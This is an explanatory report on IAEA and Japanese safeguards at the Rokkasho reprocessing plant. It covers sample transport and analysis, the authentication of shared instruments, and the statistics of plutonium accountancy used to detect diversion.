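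Inspectors at earlier plants sent their samples to the IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna. Dissolved fuel is so radioactive that only tiny amounts can be shipped easily, so the operator's staff had to prepare small dried samples. They also had to complete the shipping paperwork, and the inspectors then waited a long time for the results.

Euratom faced the same problem at La Hague in France and Sellafield in Britain. In the early 1990s it decided to avoid the cost and delay of transporting samples to a central laboratory, and it built a laboratory at each site instead (Casteleyn, Duinslaeger and colleagues, 2010, *The Euratom Safeguards On-Site Laboratories at the Reprocessing Plants*). A result at Sellafield takes 48 hours, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Euratom opens UK laboratory*.

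Rokkasho's on-site laboratory, which the LASCAR forum had recommended, opened in December 2004. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre helped set it up. According to CORDIS's *JRC's onsite nuclear safety labs mark 10th anniversary*, the laboratory was the only one of its kind outside the European Union.

### From the tank to the laboratory

Inspectors load a feeding machine with "jugs", which are plastic vials inside protective cartridges. Almost all the air has been pumped out of each vial. The inspectors give JNFL a sampling schedule, and JNFL commands the machine to release a jug into a network of aluminum pipes.

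The jug travels through the pipes at 20 meters per second. Junctions with two, three or six branches direct it to one of 23 sampling benches in six buildings. Each bench can serve up to 24 tanks and has a separate needle for each. The needle pierces the vial's seal, and the vacuum inside draws in the solution. The jug then travels through the pipes to the inspectors' laboratory without anyone having to carry it.

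JNFL owns this equipment and also uses it for its own samples, so the IAEA and Japan added the Automatic Sampling Authentication System, which makes several checks along the way.

The inspectors supply the vials. If JNFL supplied them, someone could put a little acid or uranium solution in a vial before it reached the bench, which would dilute the sample and make the tank appear to contain less plutonium than it does.

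Someone could also divert or swap the jug on its way. JNFL's sensors detect a jug when it interrupts a beam of light, which helps JNFL route the jugs and notice jams. The inspectors installed separate sensors at important points in the network. These show whether an empty jug reached the right bench and whether the full one came back to the inspectors' laboratory or went to JNFL's.

The inspectors' sensors also time the journey. If a route is 400 meters long, a jug moving at 20 meters per second should take 20 seconds. If it takes two minutes, it may have jammed, or someone may have swapped it for another.

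A fully tracked vial is still useless if it contains liquid from the wrong tank. The system is also meant to confirm that each sampling point is still connected to its declared bench, although Ehinger and Johnson do not explain how. Comparing the sample's density with that of the solution in the intended tank, as the operator did at Tokai, can provide some further evidence, unless the wrong tank holds a solution of similar density.

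The sensors track only the jug, so they cannot show whether the liquid inside is representative of the tank. The operator may not have mixed the tank thoroughly, or some water may have evaporated during sampling. If one drop of water, about 0.05 milliliters, evaporates from a 5-milliliter sample, the plutonium concentration appears about 1% too high, which is a larger error than a good laboratory would make. Ehinger and Johnson recommend that designers of future plants re-examine the sampling equipment for both evaporation and opportunities for tampering.

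### Why inspectors cannot sample every tank at once

The inspectors share laboratory benches and sampling pipes with the plant's operator, JNFL. The operator's laboratory analyzes thousands of samples to control the process, check the products and account for nuclear material, according to *Technical Review of Operator's Destructive Analyses at the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* (Sato, Toervenyi and colleagues, 2014). The sampling system follows a program, and staff have to plan each series of samples well in advance.

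This is a problem when inspectors want to verify the plant's stock at one moment. Cipiti, McDaniel and colleagues, in *Cost Effective Process Monitoring using UV-VIS-NIR Spectroscopy*, put the number of sampling points for these checks at about 20. If inspectors had to sample 20 tanks one after another and each took half an hour, the minimum time for mixing a tank at Tokai, the round would last ten hours. At full throughput, more than 8 kg of plutonium would enter the process during that time, and some of the solution would move between tanks. Inspectors could count the same plutonium twice or miss it.

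The real system can work faster than this because it can take some samples in parallel. But even after extensive planning and simulation, JNFL could not provide as many simultaneous samples as the IAEA needed. This is the reason for the smaller checks every ten days.

The need for planning also makes it hard to surprise JNFL. Inspectors can choose tanks at random, but JNFL has to schedule the samples and send out the jugs, so it learns in advance which tanks they have chosen. An operator with something to hide could move plutonium into those tanks before the samples are taken. Solution monitoring might reveal the transfer, but Ehinger and Johnson still consider the system a definite handicap for random sampling at short notice.

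### Measuring the plutonium

The laboratory's two main methods are hybrid K-edge densitometry, which is quick and needs little chemistry, and isotope dilution mass spectrometry, which takes longer but is more accurate.

The first method uses X-rays. Every element absorbs X-rays much more strongly above a certain energy, called its K-edge, and this energy is different for each element. An analyst shines X-rays through the sample and compares how many get through just below uranium's K-edge with how many get through just above it:

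uranium concentration = ln(transmission below ÷ transmission above) ÷ (jump in absorption × sample thickness)

For uranium, the jump is roughly 3.5 square centimeters per gram. If a sample 2 centimeters thick lets through 5.4 times as many X-rays below the edge as above it, the uranium concentration is ln(5.4) ÷ (3.5 × 2) = 0.24 grams per cubic centimeter, or 240 grams per liter.

Dissolved fuel contains too little plutonium for this method to measure it well directly. But the X-rays also make the uranium and plutonium atoms emit X-rays of their own, at slightly different energies. According to NMCC, the instrument uses these to find the ratio of the two metals. If the uranium concentration is 240 grams per liter and the sample contains 96 grams of uranium for every gram of plutonium, the plutonium concentration is 240 ÷ 96 = 2.5 grams per liter. Any percentage error in the uranium result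 carries over to the plutonium result.

Isotope dilution works by adding a known amount of plutonium, called a spike, whose mix of isotopes differs from the sample's. Suppose an analyst takes 1 milliliter of solution and adds 1 milligram of an isotope that the sample does not contain. After thorough mixing, a mass spectrometer heats a little of the material, turns its atoms into ions and sends them through a magnetic field. The field bends the paths of lighter ions more than those of heavier ones, so the instrument can count each isotope separately. If it finds 2.5 atoms of sample plutonium for every spike atom, the sample contained about 2.5 milligrams, or again 2.5 grams per liter.

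Losses after mixing hardly affect the result. If the analyst spills a tenth of the mixture, a tenth of the sample's plutonium and a tenth of the spike are lost, so their ratio stays the same. But an error in the amount of spike directly causes an error in the result.

Analysts normally separate the uranium from the plutonium before using the mass spectrometer, partly because uranium-238 and plutonium-238 have almost the same mass. *Measurement of non-separated U/Pu samples* (Raptis, Duhamel and colleagues, 2013) describes work for the Rokkasho laboratory on a procedure that omits the separation.

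Cipiti and colleagues compared the costs of the two methods and assumed the following errors in a computer model loosely based on Rokkasho:

| | Hybrid K-edge densitometry | Isotope dilution mass spectrometry |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | 0.8% (dissolved fuel) | 0.2% |
| Systematic error | 0.5% (dissolved fuel) | 0.2% |
| Analyst's time per sample | 20 minutes | 4 hours |
| Instrument price | $700,000 | $600,000 |
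| Annual maintenance | $15,000 | $30,000 |

The prices are more than a decade old, but the difference in labor probably still holds. An analyst would need 4 hours for 12 samples with the first method and 48 hours with the second.

As with the tank gauges, the systematic error matters most over a year. Suppose the plant dissolves 8 tonnes of plutonium in 240 batches of about 33 kg. A random error of 0.8% is about 0.27 kg per batch, but these errors partly cancel, so they typically total about 4 kg. A systematic error of 0.5% adds up to 40 kg, or five significant quantities.

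Laboratories can measure more accurately than these assumptions imply. Casteleyn and colleagues report that Euratom's on-site laboratories improved their accuracy from about 1% to better than 0.1%. The laboratories use X-ray methods for most samples and isotope dilution, which is slower, for about 10%. Analysts calibrate the X-ray methods against isotope dilution, so they can find and correct a consistent bias, such as X-ray results that are always 0.5% too high. Rokkasho has the instruments to combine the methods in this way.

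### One laboratory for two inspectorates

The laboratory occupies part of JNFL's analysis building, but it belongs to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's secretariat. The science ministry owned it when it opened. The Nuclear Material Control Center took part in its design, installation and licensing. The Center is responsible for running the laboratory safely and shares the equipment with the IAEA.

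The Nuclear Material Control Center's *Human and Financial Resources* lists 40 chemical analysts at its two laboratories, compared with 30 qualified inspectors. The Center's budget for fiscal 2026 is 4.1 billion yen, including 3.48 billion for inspections and sample analysis throughout Japan. The Rokkasho laboratory accounts for only part of these figures, but they show that analysis takes a lot of specialist labor. Ehinger and Johnson warn that such a laboratory can be expensive both to build and to operate, and advise the parties to agree early on who will pay.

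The IAEA sends its own analysts, who are also safeguards inspectors. The IAEA job notice *Safeguards Inspector (Radioanalyst)(P3)* lists chemical separation, mass spectrometry and maintenance among their duties. Some samples need preparation in hot cells, shielded enclosures where people handle material using remote-controlled arms. The analysts either do this work themselves or watch the facility's operators do it.

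The IAEA also draws up the sampling plan. According to the Nuclear Regulation Authority, staff from the IAEA and the Nuclear Material Control Center (NMCC) then analyze the samples jointly or separately, and each side evaluates the data independently. The Center's *Missions of the NMCC* describes the analyses themselves as independent.

If both inspectorates use one reading from the same mass spectrometer, they can each do their own calculations and still make the same mistake. Separate measurements on that instrument would help reveal random errors or a mishandled sample, but a bad calibration could affect both results. Ehinger and Johnson therefore want procedures that let each party keep track of its samples and control the instruments and software.

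The inspectors also have to be careful about when they share results. Suppose JNFL measures 2.52 grams of plutonium per liter and the IAEA measures 2.50. If JNFL saw the IAEA's figure first, it could declare 2.50 and hide the disagreement. Ehinger and Johnson recommend that neither the operator nor the state normally receive the IAEA's data until the operator has declared its own. JNFL therefore has to measure and report quickly to avoid delaying the comparison.

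This rule is awkward in a joint laboratory because the Center's analysts, who work for the state inspectorate, may have taken part in the measurement. For joint analyses, the IAEA has to rely partly on them not to pass the result to JNFL. The IAEA could avoid this problem by running its own laboratory, but it would then have to pay for the building, the instruments and all the staff.

The on-site laboratory shortens the wait and lowers shipping costs. It also gives the inspectors better control of their samples and lets them work with larger samples than the dried ones that go to Seibersdorf. The leftover material can go back into JNFL's process. JNFL has fewer samples to prepare, less paperwork and less risk of an accident while handling samples.

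### Checking the measurements

Ehinger and Johnson rate the laboratory's results as equal in quality to those from Seibersdorf. *The safeguards analysis applied to the RRP* (2004) describes how the Center and the IAEA tested the laboratory's new instruments together, aiming for an acceptable level of performance based on the IAEA's target values from 2000. These values are the measurement uncertainties a laboratory should be able to achieve in routine work. The IAEA updates them periodically, most recently in *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022).

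Samples arrive at Seibersdorf in anonymous containers with bar codes, so the scientists there do not know which country they come from (IAEA, 2012). Rokkasho cannot fully copy this protection, because everyone at its laboratory knows which plant the samples come from. The laboratory could still hide which tank a sample came from, or mix in test samples whose contents the analysts do not know.

Both laboratories take part in comparisons in which several laboratories measure the same material. Duhamel, Decaillon and colleagues (2014), in *Continuous Analytical Performances Monitoring at the On Site Laboratory*, report that Rokkasho has joined more of these tests since 2008, and use a statistical method called analysis of variance to separate different kinds of error. If measurements on the same day agree to within 0.05% but the monthly averages differ by 0.2%, for instance, something such as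 an instrument's calibration is changing too slowly to be revealed by repeated measurements in one afternoon.

JNFL's measurements also need checking, because its accounts are based on them. The Center does a statistical comparison of JNFL's results with the inspectors'. Suppose JNFL finds 2.51 grams per liter in a sample and the inspectors find 2.50, a difference of 0.4%. If each laboratory has a random error of 0.3%, the typical difference between them is √(0.3² + 0.3²), or about 0.42%, so chance could easily explain this one. But if JNFL's figure is 0.4% higher on average over 50 samples, chance is unlikely to be the explanation, because the random error in the average is only about 0.06%. One of the laboratories probably has a bias, or someone may be altering results.

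The comparison would not show which of these explanations is right, so since 2012 JNFL, the IAEA and the Japanese authorities have also carried out technical reviews of JNFL's laboratory. According to Sato and colleagues, the reviewers check whether JNFL has made the improvements it promised earlier, examine its quality system through documents and demonstrations, and assess its results, including those from comparisons with other laboratories. Specialists from each organization discuss problems directly with the laboratory staff and then make recommendations.

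Sato worked for JNFL, so this is partly the operator's account. But watching a chemist perform a procedure can reveal a cause that would not show up in statistics, such as the habit at Karlsruhe of filtering samples before analysis. The Nuclear Regulation Authority expects the follow-up to continue after the plant enters commercial operation.

### A laboratory waiting for work

In 2012, the Rokkasho laboratory was analyzing about 80 samples a year, and the IAEA expected it to be able to handle 350 once the plant was fully operational. Seibersdorf was then receiving about 600 samples of nuclear material a year from the rest of the world, so another 350 from Rokkasho would have increased that number by more than half.

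Simpler measurements could reduce this load. Cipiti and colleagues used their model to test spectroscopy, which identifies plutonium by the light it absorbs and takes an analyst about five minutes. Assuming an error of 1%, they found that using it for all the tanks inside the process made diversions too hard to detect. They avoided this problem by using it only where there was little plutonium, because even a large percentage error there amounts to very few grams. This limited use would replace about ten mass spectrometry measurements a month and cut their yearly cost from nearly $50,000 to $6,000.

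Staff at a quiet laboratory also have trouble keeping up their skills. They can practice on test samples, but this does not recreate the pressure of a running plant, where new samples keep arriving and some results are urgent. The IAEA's job notice gives seven years as the normal maximum stay for professional staff, so few of the IAEA analysts who worked at Rokkasho during the test runs with spent fuel in the 2000s are likely to be there when commercial operation starts. The Control Center's report for fiscal 2025 describes a study of how to run the laboratory that draws on experience from those tests.

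The same study looked at backup arrangements. The Nuclear Material Control Center says it has also been discussing with the Japanese government and the IAEA, since at least fiscal 2024, what to do if a fire or similar event makes the laboratory unusable. In November 2025, its staff held an emergency drill that assumed an accident in the laboratory during the analysis of safeguards samples, according to the Center's summary. They practiced the emergency response, which is a separate problem from finding somewhere else to analyze the samples.

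The Center does not describe the substitute arrangements in its 2025 report. It might use its other laboratory, at Tokai, but samples reach it by road, and some need treatment before they leave their plant. The Center lists shielded analysis cells and a hybrid K-edge densitometer among the main equipment at Rokkasho but not at Tokai. Inspectors could also send samples to Seibersdorf, but they would again have to prepare and ship small amounts of material and wait for the results. If JNFL's laboratory is in the same building, a fire might close it too, and JNFL would then have trouble producing the figures that inspectors are supposed to check.

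## Instruments shared by the IAEA, Japan and the operator

Almost every safeguards instrument at Rokkasho has more than one user. Apart from software, Ehinger and Johnson group the equipment into 18 systems, and the IAEA has only one of them to itself:

| Who uses the system | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA and Japanese inspectors | 12 | Cameras and detectors at fuel receipt, gauges on the 12 key tanks, the MOX canister station |
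| IAEA, Japanese inspectors and JNFL | 5 | Gauges on about 80 other vessels, neutron detectors on the glove boxes, counters for hulls and waste crates |
| IAEA alone | 1 | A portable scale and gamma detector for bottles of uranium oxide |

The users of a system do not always own it. JNFL owns the sampling equipment, for example.

Separate equipment is easy to justify for the uranium bottles because the equipment is standard and portable, so sharing it would save very little. An inspector picks bottles at random, notifies JNFL through the state inspector, then sets up the scale and detector and measures each bottle's weight and enrichment at the same time.

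### Why the parties share

*Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009) calls sharing "the only viable solution" for meeting the IAEA's goals at highly automated plants. Tolk worked at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States and Zendel at the IAEA. Sharing spreads the cost of buying, running and maintaining equipment, and it exposes technicians to less radiation because they have fewer instruments to service. It also helps the IAEA comply with the standard safeguards agreement, which requires it to make full use of the state's own accounting system and avoid unnecessary duplication.

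Sharing instruments saves space, which matters as much as money. A second detector beside a waste line needs its own mounting, power supply and cable route. A second set of dip tubes would require more openings in a tank and more pipes through the shielding. Inspectors would also have to check each extra pipe when they verify the plant's design.

Tolk and Zendel also list serious drawbacks. Outsiders may doubt that the IAEA reached its conclusions independently. An operator that knows exactly how an instrument performs may be able to defeat it more easily. Protecting a shared instrument can also cost more than sharing it saves.

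### What the IAEA has to be sure of

Ehinger and Johnson set out three assurances that sharing requires. The data must be genuine. JNFL must not be able to use shared data to shape its declarations. And the Japanese state must not be able to use its knowledge of the system to help JNFL defeat it. Most of the protective measures serve mainly one of these purposes:

| What the IAEA needs | What could go wrong | Main measures |
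|---|---|---|
| Genuine data | Someone alters a reading or feeds a false signal into a cable | Tamper-indicating enclosures, protected cable, digital signatures, checks with portable instruments |
| An independent declaration | JNFL adjusts its figures to match the inspectors' | Encryption, and release of data only after JNFL has declared |
| No help from the state in cheating | State inspectors tell JNFL where an instrument is weak | Third-party vulnerability tests, limits on access, comparison of related data, short-notice visits and samples |

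For unattended systems, Ehinger and Johnson want as much confidence in the data as banks and intelligence agencies expect for sensitive information.

### Protecting the data

A tamper-indicating enclosure must show afterward that somebody got in, though it need not keep a determined person out. Tolk, Merkle and Aparo (2008), in *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator*, explain that this protection has to cover the sensors, the electronics that process their signals, and every cable that carries raw data. Inspectors then have to check the enclosures and the conduit around the cables for damage. Operators like JNFL must provide escorts for these visits, and sometimes scaffolding.

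Tolk and colleagues describe an unnamed plant where the designers put the electronics far from the sensors and left the cables between them unprotected. Correcting this took several hundred meters of special conduit. Workers could pull cable through only a limited length of conduit at a time, so it also needed sealed junction boxes, which inspectors also had to check. Much of this would have been unnecessary if the electronics had been closer to the sensors.

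The alternative to protecting a long cable is to sign the data at the sensor. A small computer there holds a secret number, called a private key, and uses it to calculate a digital signature for each reading. The IAEA can check the signature with a matching public key, which cannot be used to create new signatures. If the instrument signs the record "tank 4, 14:05, 2,000 liters" and somebody later changes the volume to 1,990 liters, the signature will no longer match, and only someone with the private key could make one that does. A time stamp on each record helps inspectors notice if somebody deletes a record or resends an old one.

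Specialists call this "sign and forward" because the instrument signs the data before passing them on. Signed data can travel through ordinary cables. Tolk and colleagues mention at least one installation where the data travel over the host country's network and are stored on its computers.

Poland, Drayer and colleagues (2013), in *Authenticated Sensor Interface Device for Joint Use Safeguards Applications*, built a prototype that authenticates sensor data for several users. It sends each party its own copy of the data through a one-way link, so nobody can use the link to interfere with the sensor or break into another party's network. The device also keeps the raw readings on a memory card, which an inspector can collect if transmission fails.

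A signature shows only that the data have not changed since the computer signed them. If someone puts shielding in front of a neutron detector, the count will be too low, but the signature will still be valid. So inspectors also need to test the instruments. They can place a sealed radioactive source of known strength beside a detector and see whether the count is as expected, or connect a portable gauge to a pressure line.

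Inspectors can check an optical cable by sending a pulse of light along it and timing the reflections. The timing of an unexpected reflection shows them where on the cable to look. Light travels about 20 centimeters in a billionth of a second inside the glass, so a new splice 50 meters away would return a reflection after about half a millionth of a second.

### Who sees the data first

As with laboratory samples, JNFL has to declare its own results before it sees the IAEA's. Tolk and Zendel point out that it could otherwise exploit ordinary measurement error.

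Suppose a batch of dissolved fuel contains 33.00 kg of plutonium and the IAEA's reading is 32.95 kg. If JNFL knew this, it could declare 32.95 kg. The other 50 grams would never enter the accounts, so JNFL could remove them later without causing a shortfall in them. If the IAEA's readings were this low for 120 of the 240 batches in a year, JNFL could remove 6 kg. It would have to declare the other batches honestly, and a long statistical comparison might reveal the pattern.

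Encryption is part of this protection. Tolk and Zendel advise the IAEA to treat any unencrypted data that leave a sealed enclosure as already shared, even if nobody is supposed to read them. A digital signature prevents undetected changes but does not keep the data secret.

Delaying JNFL's access to the data is practical for a canister scale, because JNFL can weigh the canister on its own equipment. It is impossible for the gauges on the 80 less important vessels, because JNFL needs their readings to run the plant. JNFL also uses the glove-box detectors to prepare its declarations. Poland and colleagues write that the parties must agree on additional measures in such cases. Short-notice samples and comparisons with neighboring tanks can help, but they do not provide the independence of a separate measurement. Tolk and colleagues suggest that sharing an instrument may be a bad idea if the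 operator cannot wait for its data.

### Treating a partner as a possible adversary

Japanese state inspectors share nearly all of the IAEA's instruments, so they know a great deal about how the instruments work. Nobody has accused them of misusing this knowledge. But the IAEA must check the state as well as the operator, and consider what would happen if the two worked together.

When the IAEA tests equipment for weaknesses, it therefore assumes a very capable opponent. Tolk and Zendel describe one with a government's computing power, expert code-breakers, and factories that can make exact copies of the enclosures. This opponent knows everything about the system except its passwords and secret keys, and has plenty of time to study it on site.

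Even routine information could help such an opponent. If a neutron detector triggers a camera, a partner who sees when the camera starts can work out how strong a signal the detector needs. The IAEA therefore has to disguise the trigger signal. Data showing that an instrument has failed are useful for arranging repairs, but a cheat could also use them to learn when the instrument is not monitoring.

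Tolk and Zendel report that partners often ask, "Why don't you trust us?" They answer that the trust these partners want would often let them alter the equipment or the data, and the IAEA could then no longer defend its conclusions. They add that without adequate protection, "I don't know" is the only valid answer when people ask whether anyone has ever tried to tamper with the IAEA's equipment.

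A formal agreement sets the terms for each shared instrument, and the head of the IAEA's safeguards department has to approve it. The IAEA must analyze the instrument's weaknesses under the planned sharing arrangement, in addition to the analysis it does before approving any equipment for inspections. Ehinger and Johnson want a third party to test every system, including those that only the IAEA uses. An outsider is more likely to question assumptions that the designers and users have come to accept.

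These rules are inconvenient for the operator. It cannot open a shared instrument without someone from the IAEA present, and the IAEA has to approve and install any software update. If the instrument fails at night, the operator may have to wait for an inspector before anyone can look inside. But the protection also benefits an honest operator, according to Tolk and colleagues, because without it a simple data error could make the operator look guilty of diverting plutonium.

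### The waste drum instrument

The parties at Rokkasho decided against sharing at least one instrument because of the cost. JNFL measures drums of low-activity waste from the powder stage with its Waste Drum Assay System, which counts neutrons and analyzes gamma rays. Inspectors were originally going to use it too, but Ehinger and Johnson report that the cost of authenticating it "could not be justified".

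JNFL still uses the system for its declarations. Inspectors check them by measuring randomly selected drums with the gamma detector on a trolley. The detector's software can estimate the plutonium in a drum without relying on JNFL's isotope figures, so this check is more independent than many made with shared equipment.

The disadvantage is that inspectors measure only some of the drums and have to be present when they do. Suppose the plant fills 800 drums in a year and an inspector measures 40 of them, which takes ten hours at 15 minutes each. If someone has hidden 8 kg of plutonium in 80 drums, 100 grams in each, the inspector has about a 99% chance of measuring at least one of them. If the same amount is in only four drums, the chance falls to about 19%. A shared instrument could have given inspectors data on every drum, but they would have had to trust JNFL's equipment.

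This was probably the right decision for waste that normally contains little plutonium and moves in drums that an inspector can approach, but it would not work for a tank in a sealed cell.

### Was sharing a mistake?

LASCAR had accepted sharing, but in 2009 Ehinger and Johnson advised avoiding it wherever possible. The next year they wrote only that separately owned systems "may be a better choice when possible". They also accept that a plant's physical constraints will always require some sharing.

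Much of the disagreement is about whether the expense at Rokkasho came from sharing itself or from protecting the instruments too late. Johnson and Ehinger think earlier coordination and proper vulnerability tests could have avoided much of the retrofitting. Tolk and Zendel also warn that adding authentication to a finished design is expensive and may be impossible. The IAEA policy on joint use that Tolk and colleagues cite took effect in April 2006, 15 years after the Rokkasho project office opened. Neither of Ehinger and Johnson's reports gives figures that separate the cost of sharing from the cost of the delay.

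An instrument that the IAEA owns alone still needs a sealed enclosure, protected data and a vulnerability test if it is left unattended in JNFL's plant. The main advantages of sole ownership are that the IAEA can choose the design, keep the readings to itself and repair the instrument without stopping equipment that JNFL needs. These advantages matter most where a measurement largely determines the plutonium accounts, as in the input and output tanks.

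Another option is to use the operator's data only as supporting evidence. *Prototype Hardware and Software for the Secure Branching of Facility Instrumentation*, by Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues, describes a small box that engineers insert in the operator's signal line close to the sensor. The line runs straight through the box, so the operator's equipment keeps working even if the box loses power. Electronics inside copy the digital signal without altering the original, then sign and encrypt the copy for the inspectors. The box cannot detect an inaccurate sensor, and the prototype did not yet have a tamper-indicating enclosure.

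Sandia and Euratom later tried the system at the Springfields nuclear fuel plant in England. In *Field Trial of the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)*, Thomas, Hymel and colleagues present it as a supplement to the inspectors' own instruments, which could help inspectors investigate anomalies. In *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards*, Finch, Hamel and colleagues (2019) suggest starting with data that operators are unlikely to consider sensitive. Their example is a plant that packs spent fuel for burial, where cranes already record the weight and movement of each load.

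### J-MOX still relies on sharing

After their experience at Rokkasho, the parties still chose joint use at J-MOX, the fuel plant next door. J-MOX is designed to make up to 130 tonnes of fuel a year on automated production lines. Chew and colleagues describe plans for more than 20 unattended systems to measure its nuclear material and more than 50 surveillance cameras. The IAEA, the Japan Safeguards Office and JNFL each own and maintain part of the equipment, and each hires its own contractors. They use standard components and data-collection software so that the systems will work together.

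The biggest change from Rokkasho is how the parties approve equipment. In early 2006, well before construction began, they set up a Joint Technical Committee with members from the IAEA, the Safeguards Office, the Nuclear Material Control Center and JNFL. The committee reviews each shared system's requirements, design, test plans and results, and maintenance plan, and must approve each stage before work moves to the next. At Rokkasho, many shared instruments were already in place when the IAEA had to find a way to authenticate them.

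The committee usually meets twice a year at Rokkasho, and developers attend when necessary. Some of the designs have already been used at another Japanese plutonium fuel plant, where inspectors' experience led to improvements. Approval by the committee does not replace a third-party vulnerability test, because its members represent the organizations that will use the equipment.

The parties' suppliers also overlap. *JAEA's Contribution to Development of J-MOX Safeguards System* (2014) reports that Los Alamos National Laboratory designed and built two measuring systems for Japan's nuclear regulator. The same laboratory is developing a system for JNFL and supports the IAEA's work on measuring equipment. Sharing a supplier makes the systems easier to fit together, but a mistaken assumption at Los Alamos could affect instruments belonging to different parties.

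J-MOX is still under construction. JAIF, Japan's nuclear industry association, reports that one of JNFL's applications for design approval covers about 500 pieces of equipment. While construction is delayed, safeguards equipment bought early can age in storage and its software can go out of date. The IAEA can send spare cameras to other plants, but instruments built specially for J-MOX are harder to use elsewhere.

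Los Alamos is developing a system for JNFL that will measure plutonium left in the glove boxes. JNFL will own the system, but the IAEA needs a copy of the signals that it can trust. An ordinary cable splitter can't provide this, because its branches remain electrically connected and equipment on JNFL's side could affect the signal the IAEA receives.

*Data Splitter for Joint Use with Oversight Agencies* (2015) describes a splitter for neutron detectors that addresses this. It transmits each copy of the signal as light, so neither party's equipment is electrically connected to the other's. In laboratory tests, DeRoller, Poland and Chapman could not make pulses disappear from the IAEA's copy by interfering with the other branch. But the splitter was only a demonstration device, and its input and output cables were unprotected.

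J-MOX needs a solution that covers the whole path from the detectors to the IAEA's computer, at a price the parties can accept for an entire network of glove boxes. According to Chew and colleagues, the IAEA has asked for American support to work with Los Alamos on a cheaper method that still lets the IAEA control the authentication of the detectors.

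## Near-real-time accountancy and what it can detect

The gauges, detectors and laboratories at Rokkasho supply the figures for the plant's plutonium accounts. Near-real-time accountancy means closing these accounts every few days or weeks while the plant runs, then testing the series of results for signs of a loss. It detects a large, sudden theft much better than a slow one, mainly because of how measurement errors add up.

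### The balance and its error

For any area of the plant and any period, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is:

MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

If every measurement were perfect, the MUF would be zero whenever no material was missing. In practice, each of the four terms has some error, so the MUF varies even when all the material is there. As with the tank gauges, random errors partly cancel out over time, while systematic errors accumulate.

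Inspectors therefore need to know the standard deviation of the MUF, which measures how much it typically differs from its true value. For large reprocessing plants, the standard deviation is commonly assumed to be 1% of the plutonium that passes through. For Rokkasho's 8,000 kg a year, that is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

The test also needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. In the 1970s, a group of outside experts who advise the IAEA recommended a 90 to 95% chance of detecting a diversion and a 5% chance of a false alarm. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, used 95% and 5% to work out the smallest loss that accountancy can be expected to detect. Lyman worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. The calculation has two steps:

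alarm threshold = 1.645 × 80 kg = 132 kg

detectable loss = (1.645 + 1.645) × 80 kg = 263 kg

When no material is missing, MUF exceeds 1.645 standard deviations, or 132 kg, in only one year out of 20, so this threshold gives the 5% false-alarm rate. But if 132 kg were missing, measurement error would push MUF below the threshold half the time. For MUF to exceed the threshold 95% of the time, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations larger, for a total of about 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities.

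Other published estimates for a plant of this size differ slightly. Lyman cites Marvin Miller's estimate of 246 kg, and the 3.3% rule that OTA described gives 211 kg. The calculation is the same each time, but Miller's figure implies about 7.5 tonnes of plutonium a year, while OTA assumed 6.4 tonnes.

Lyman describes the 246 kg as the amount someone would have to divert before anyone could conclude with 95% certainty that a diversion had occurred. That is slightly too strong, because a smaller loss can also set off the alarm, though it is less likely to.

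### Monthly balances

Closing the balance every month makes each error smaller because less plutonium has passed through. One-twelfth of 8,000 kg is 667 kg, and 1% of that is 6.7 kg. The detectable loss falls to 3.29 × 6.7, or about 22 kg. The table compares the chance of an alarm for the two periods:

| Plutonium missing at the end of the period | Yearly balance | Monthly balance |
|---|---|---|
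| None (false alarm) | 5% | 5% |
| 8 kg | 6% | 33% |
| 22 kg | 9% | 95% |
| 80 kg | 26% | Almost certain |
| 263 kg | 95% | Almost certain |

The theft of 8 kg barely changes the chance of an alarm when the balance is yearly. With a monthly balance, inspectors have about a one-in-three chance of detecting the same theft if it all happens within the month. The shorter period therefore helps against abrupt diversion, but the chance of detection is far below the 95% goal.

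A diverter who takes 8 kg evenly over a year removes 0.67 kg a month, a tenth of the monthly standard deviation of 6.7 kg. The ratio is the same for the full year, when the standard deviation is 80 kg. If inspectors closed the balance every ten days, the diverter would take about 0.22 kg in each period, against a standard deviation of 2.2 kg. As long as the error is systematic, shorter periods reduce the loss and the error by the same factor.

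If the errors were random, with each month's independent of the others, the standard deviation for the year would be 23 kg (6.7 × √12) instead of 80 kg. Inspectors could then expect to detect a total loss of about 76 kg, which is still more than nine significant quantities. Real measurements contain both random and systematic errors.

Testing the whole series of balances helps inspectors notice changes. Suppose the first five monthly balances show shortfalls of 3.1, 2.6, 3.4, 2.9 and 3.0 kg. A constant measurement bias of about 3 kg would explain them. If the sixth balance shows a shortfall of 11 kg, the 8 kg jump stands out even if nobody knows what caused the original 3 kg. But the first five balances would look the same if the bias were 2.3 kg and someone had been taking 0.7 kg every month from the start.

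*Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) presents weekly near-real-time accountancy as a way to better detect protracted diversion. However, the Miller result it cites is that weekly inventories could reveal an abrupt diversion of one significant quantity. The arithmetic above supports Miller's result but gives much less reason to expect better detection of protracted diversion.

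### How accurate the measurements would have to be

Detecting a loss of 8 kg over a year with the same confidence would require a standard deviation of no more than 2.4 kg (8 ÷ 3.29), or 0.03% of the year's plutonium.

The assumed 1% may be too pessimistic for the main process streams. JAEA kept systematic errors in tank volume below 0.1% at Tokai, and Euratom's on-site laboratories report an accuracy better than 0.1%. If volume and concentration each have a systematic error of 0.1% at both the input and the output, and these four errors are independent, they combine to 0.2%, or 16 kg a year, and the detectable loss is about 53 kg.

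This is a fifth of the earlier figure but still more than six significant quantities. A bias that affects the input and output equally would cancel out, which could reduce the figure further. But the calculation leaves out the plutonium in the hulls and liquid waste, where measurements are much worse.

Kuperman and colleagues saw no progress on measurement uncertainty in the chemical process between 1990 and 2001, since the IAEA's expected value for closing a balance was 1% in both years. The IAEA's 2019 design guide still gives 1–2% as an example for measurements once sampling and uneven mixing are included. Even the best laboratory results don't establish the overall uncertainty, because a sample can be analyzed precisely and still not represent poorly mixed material.

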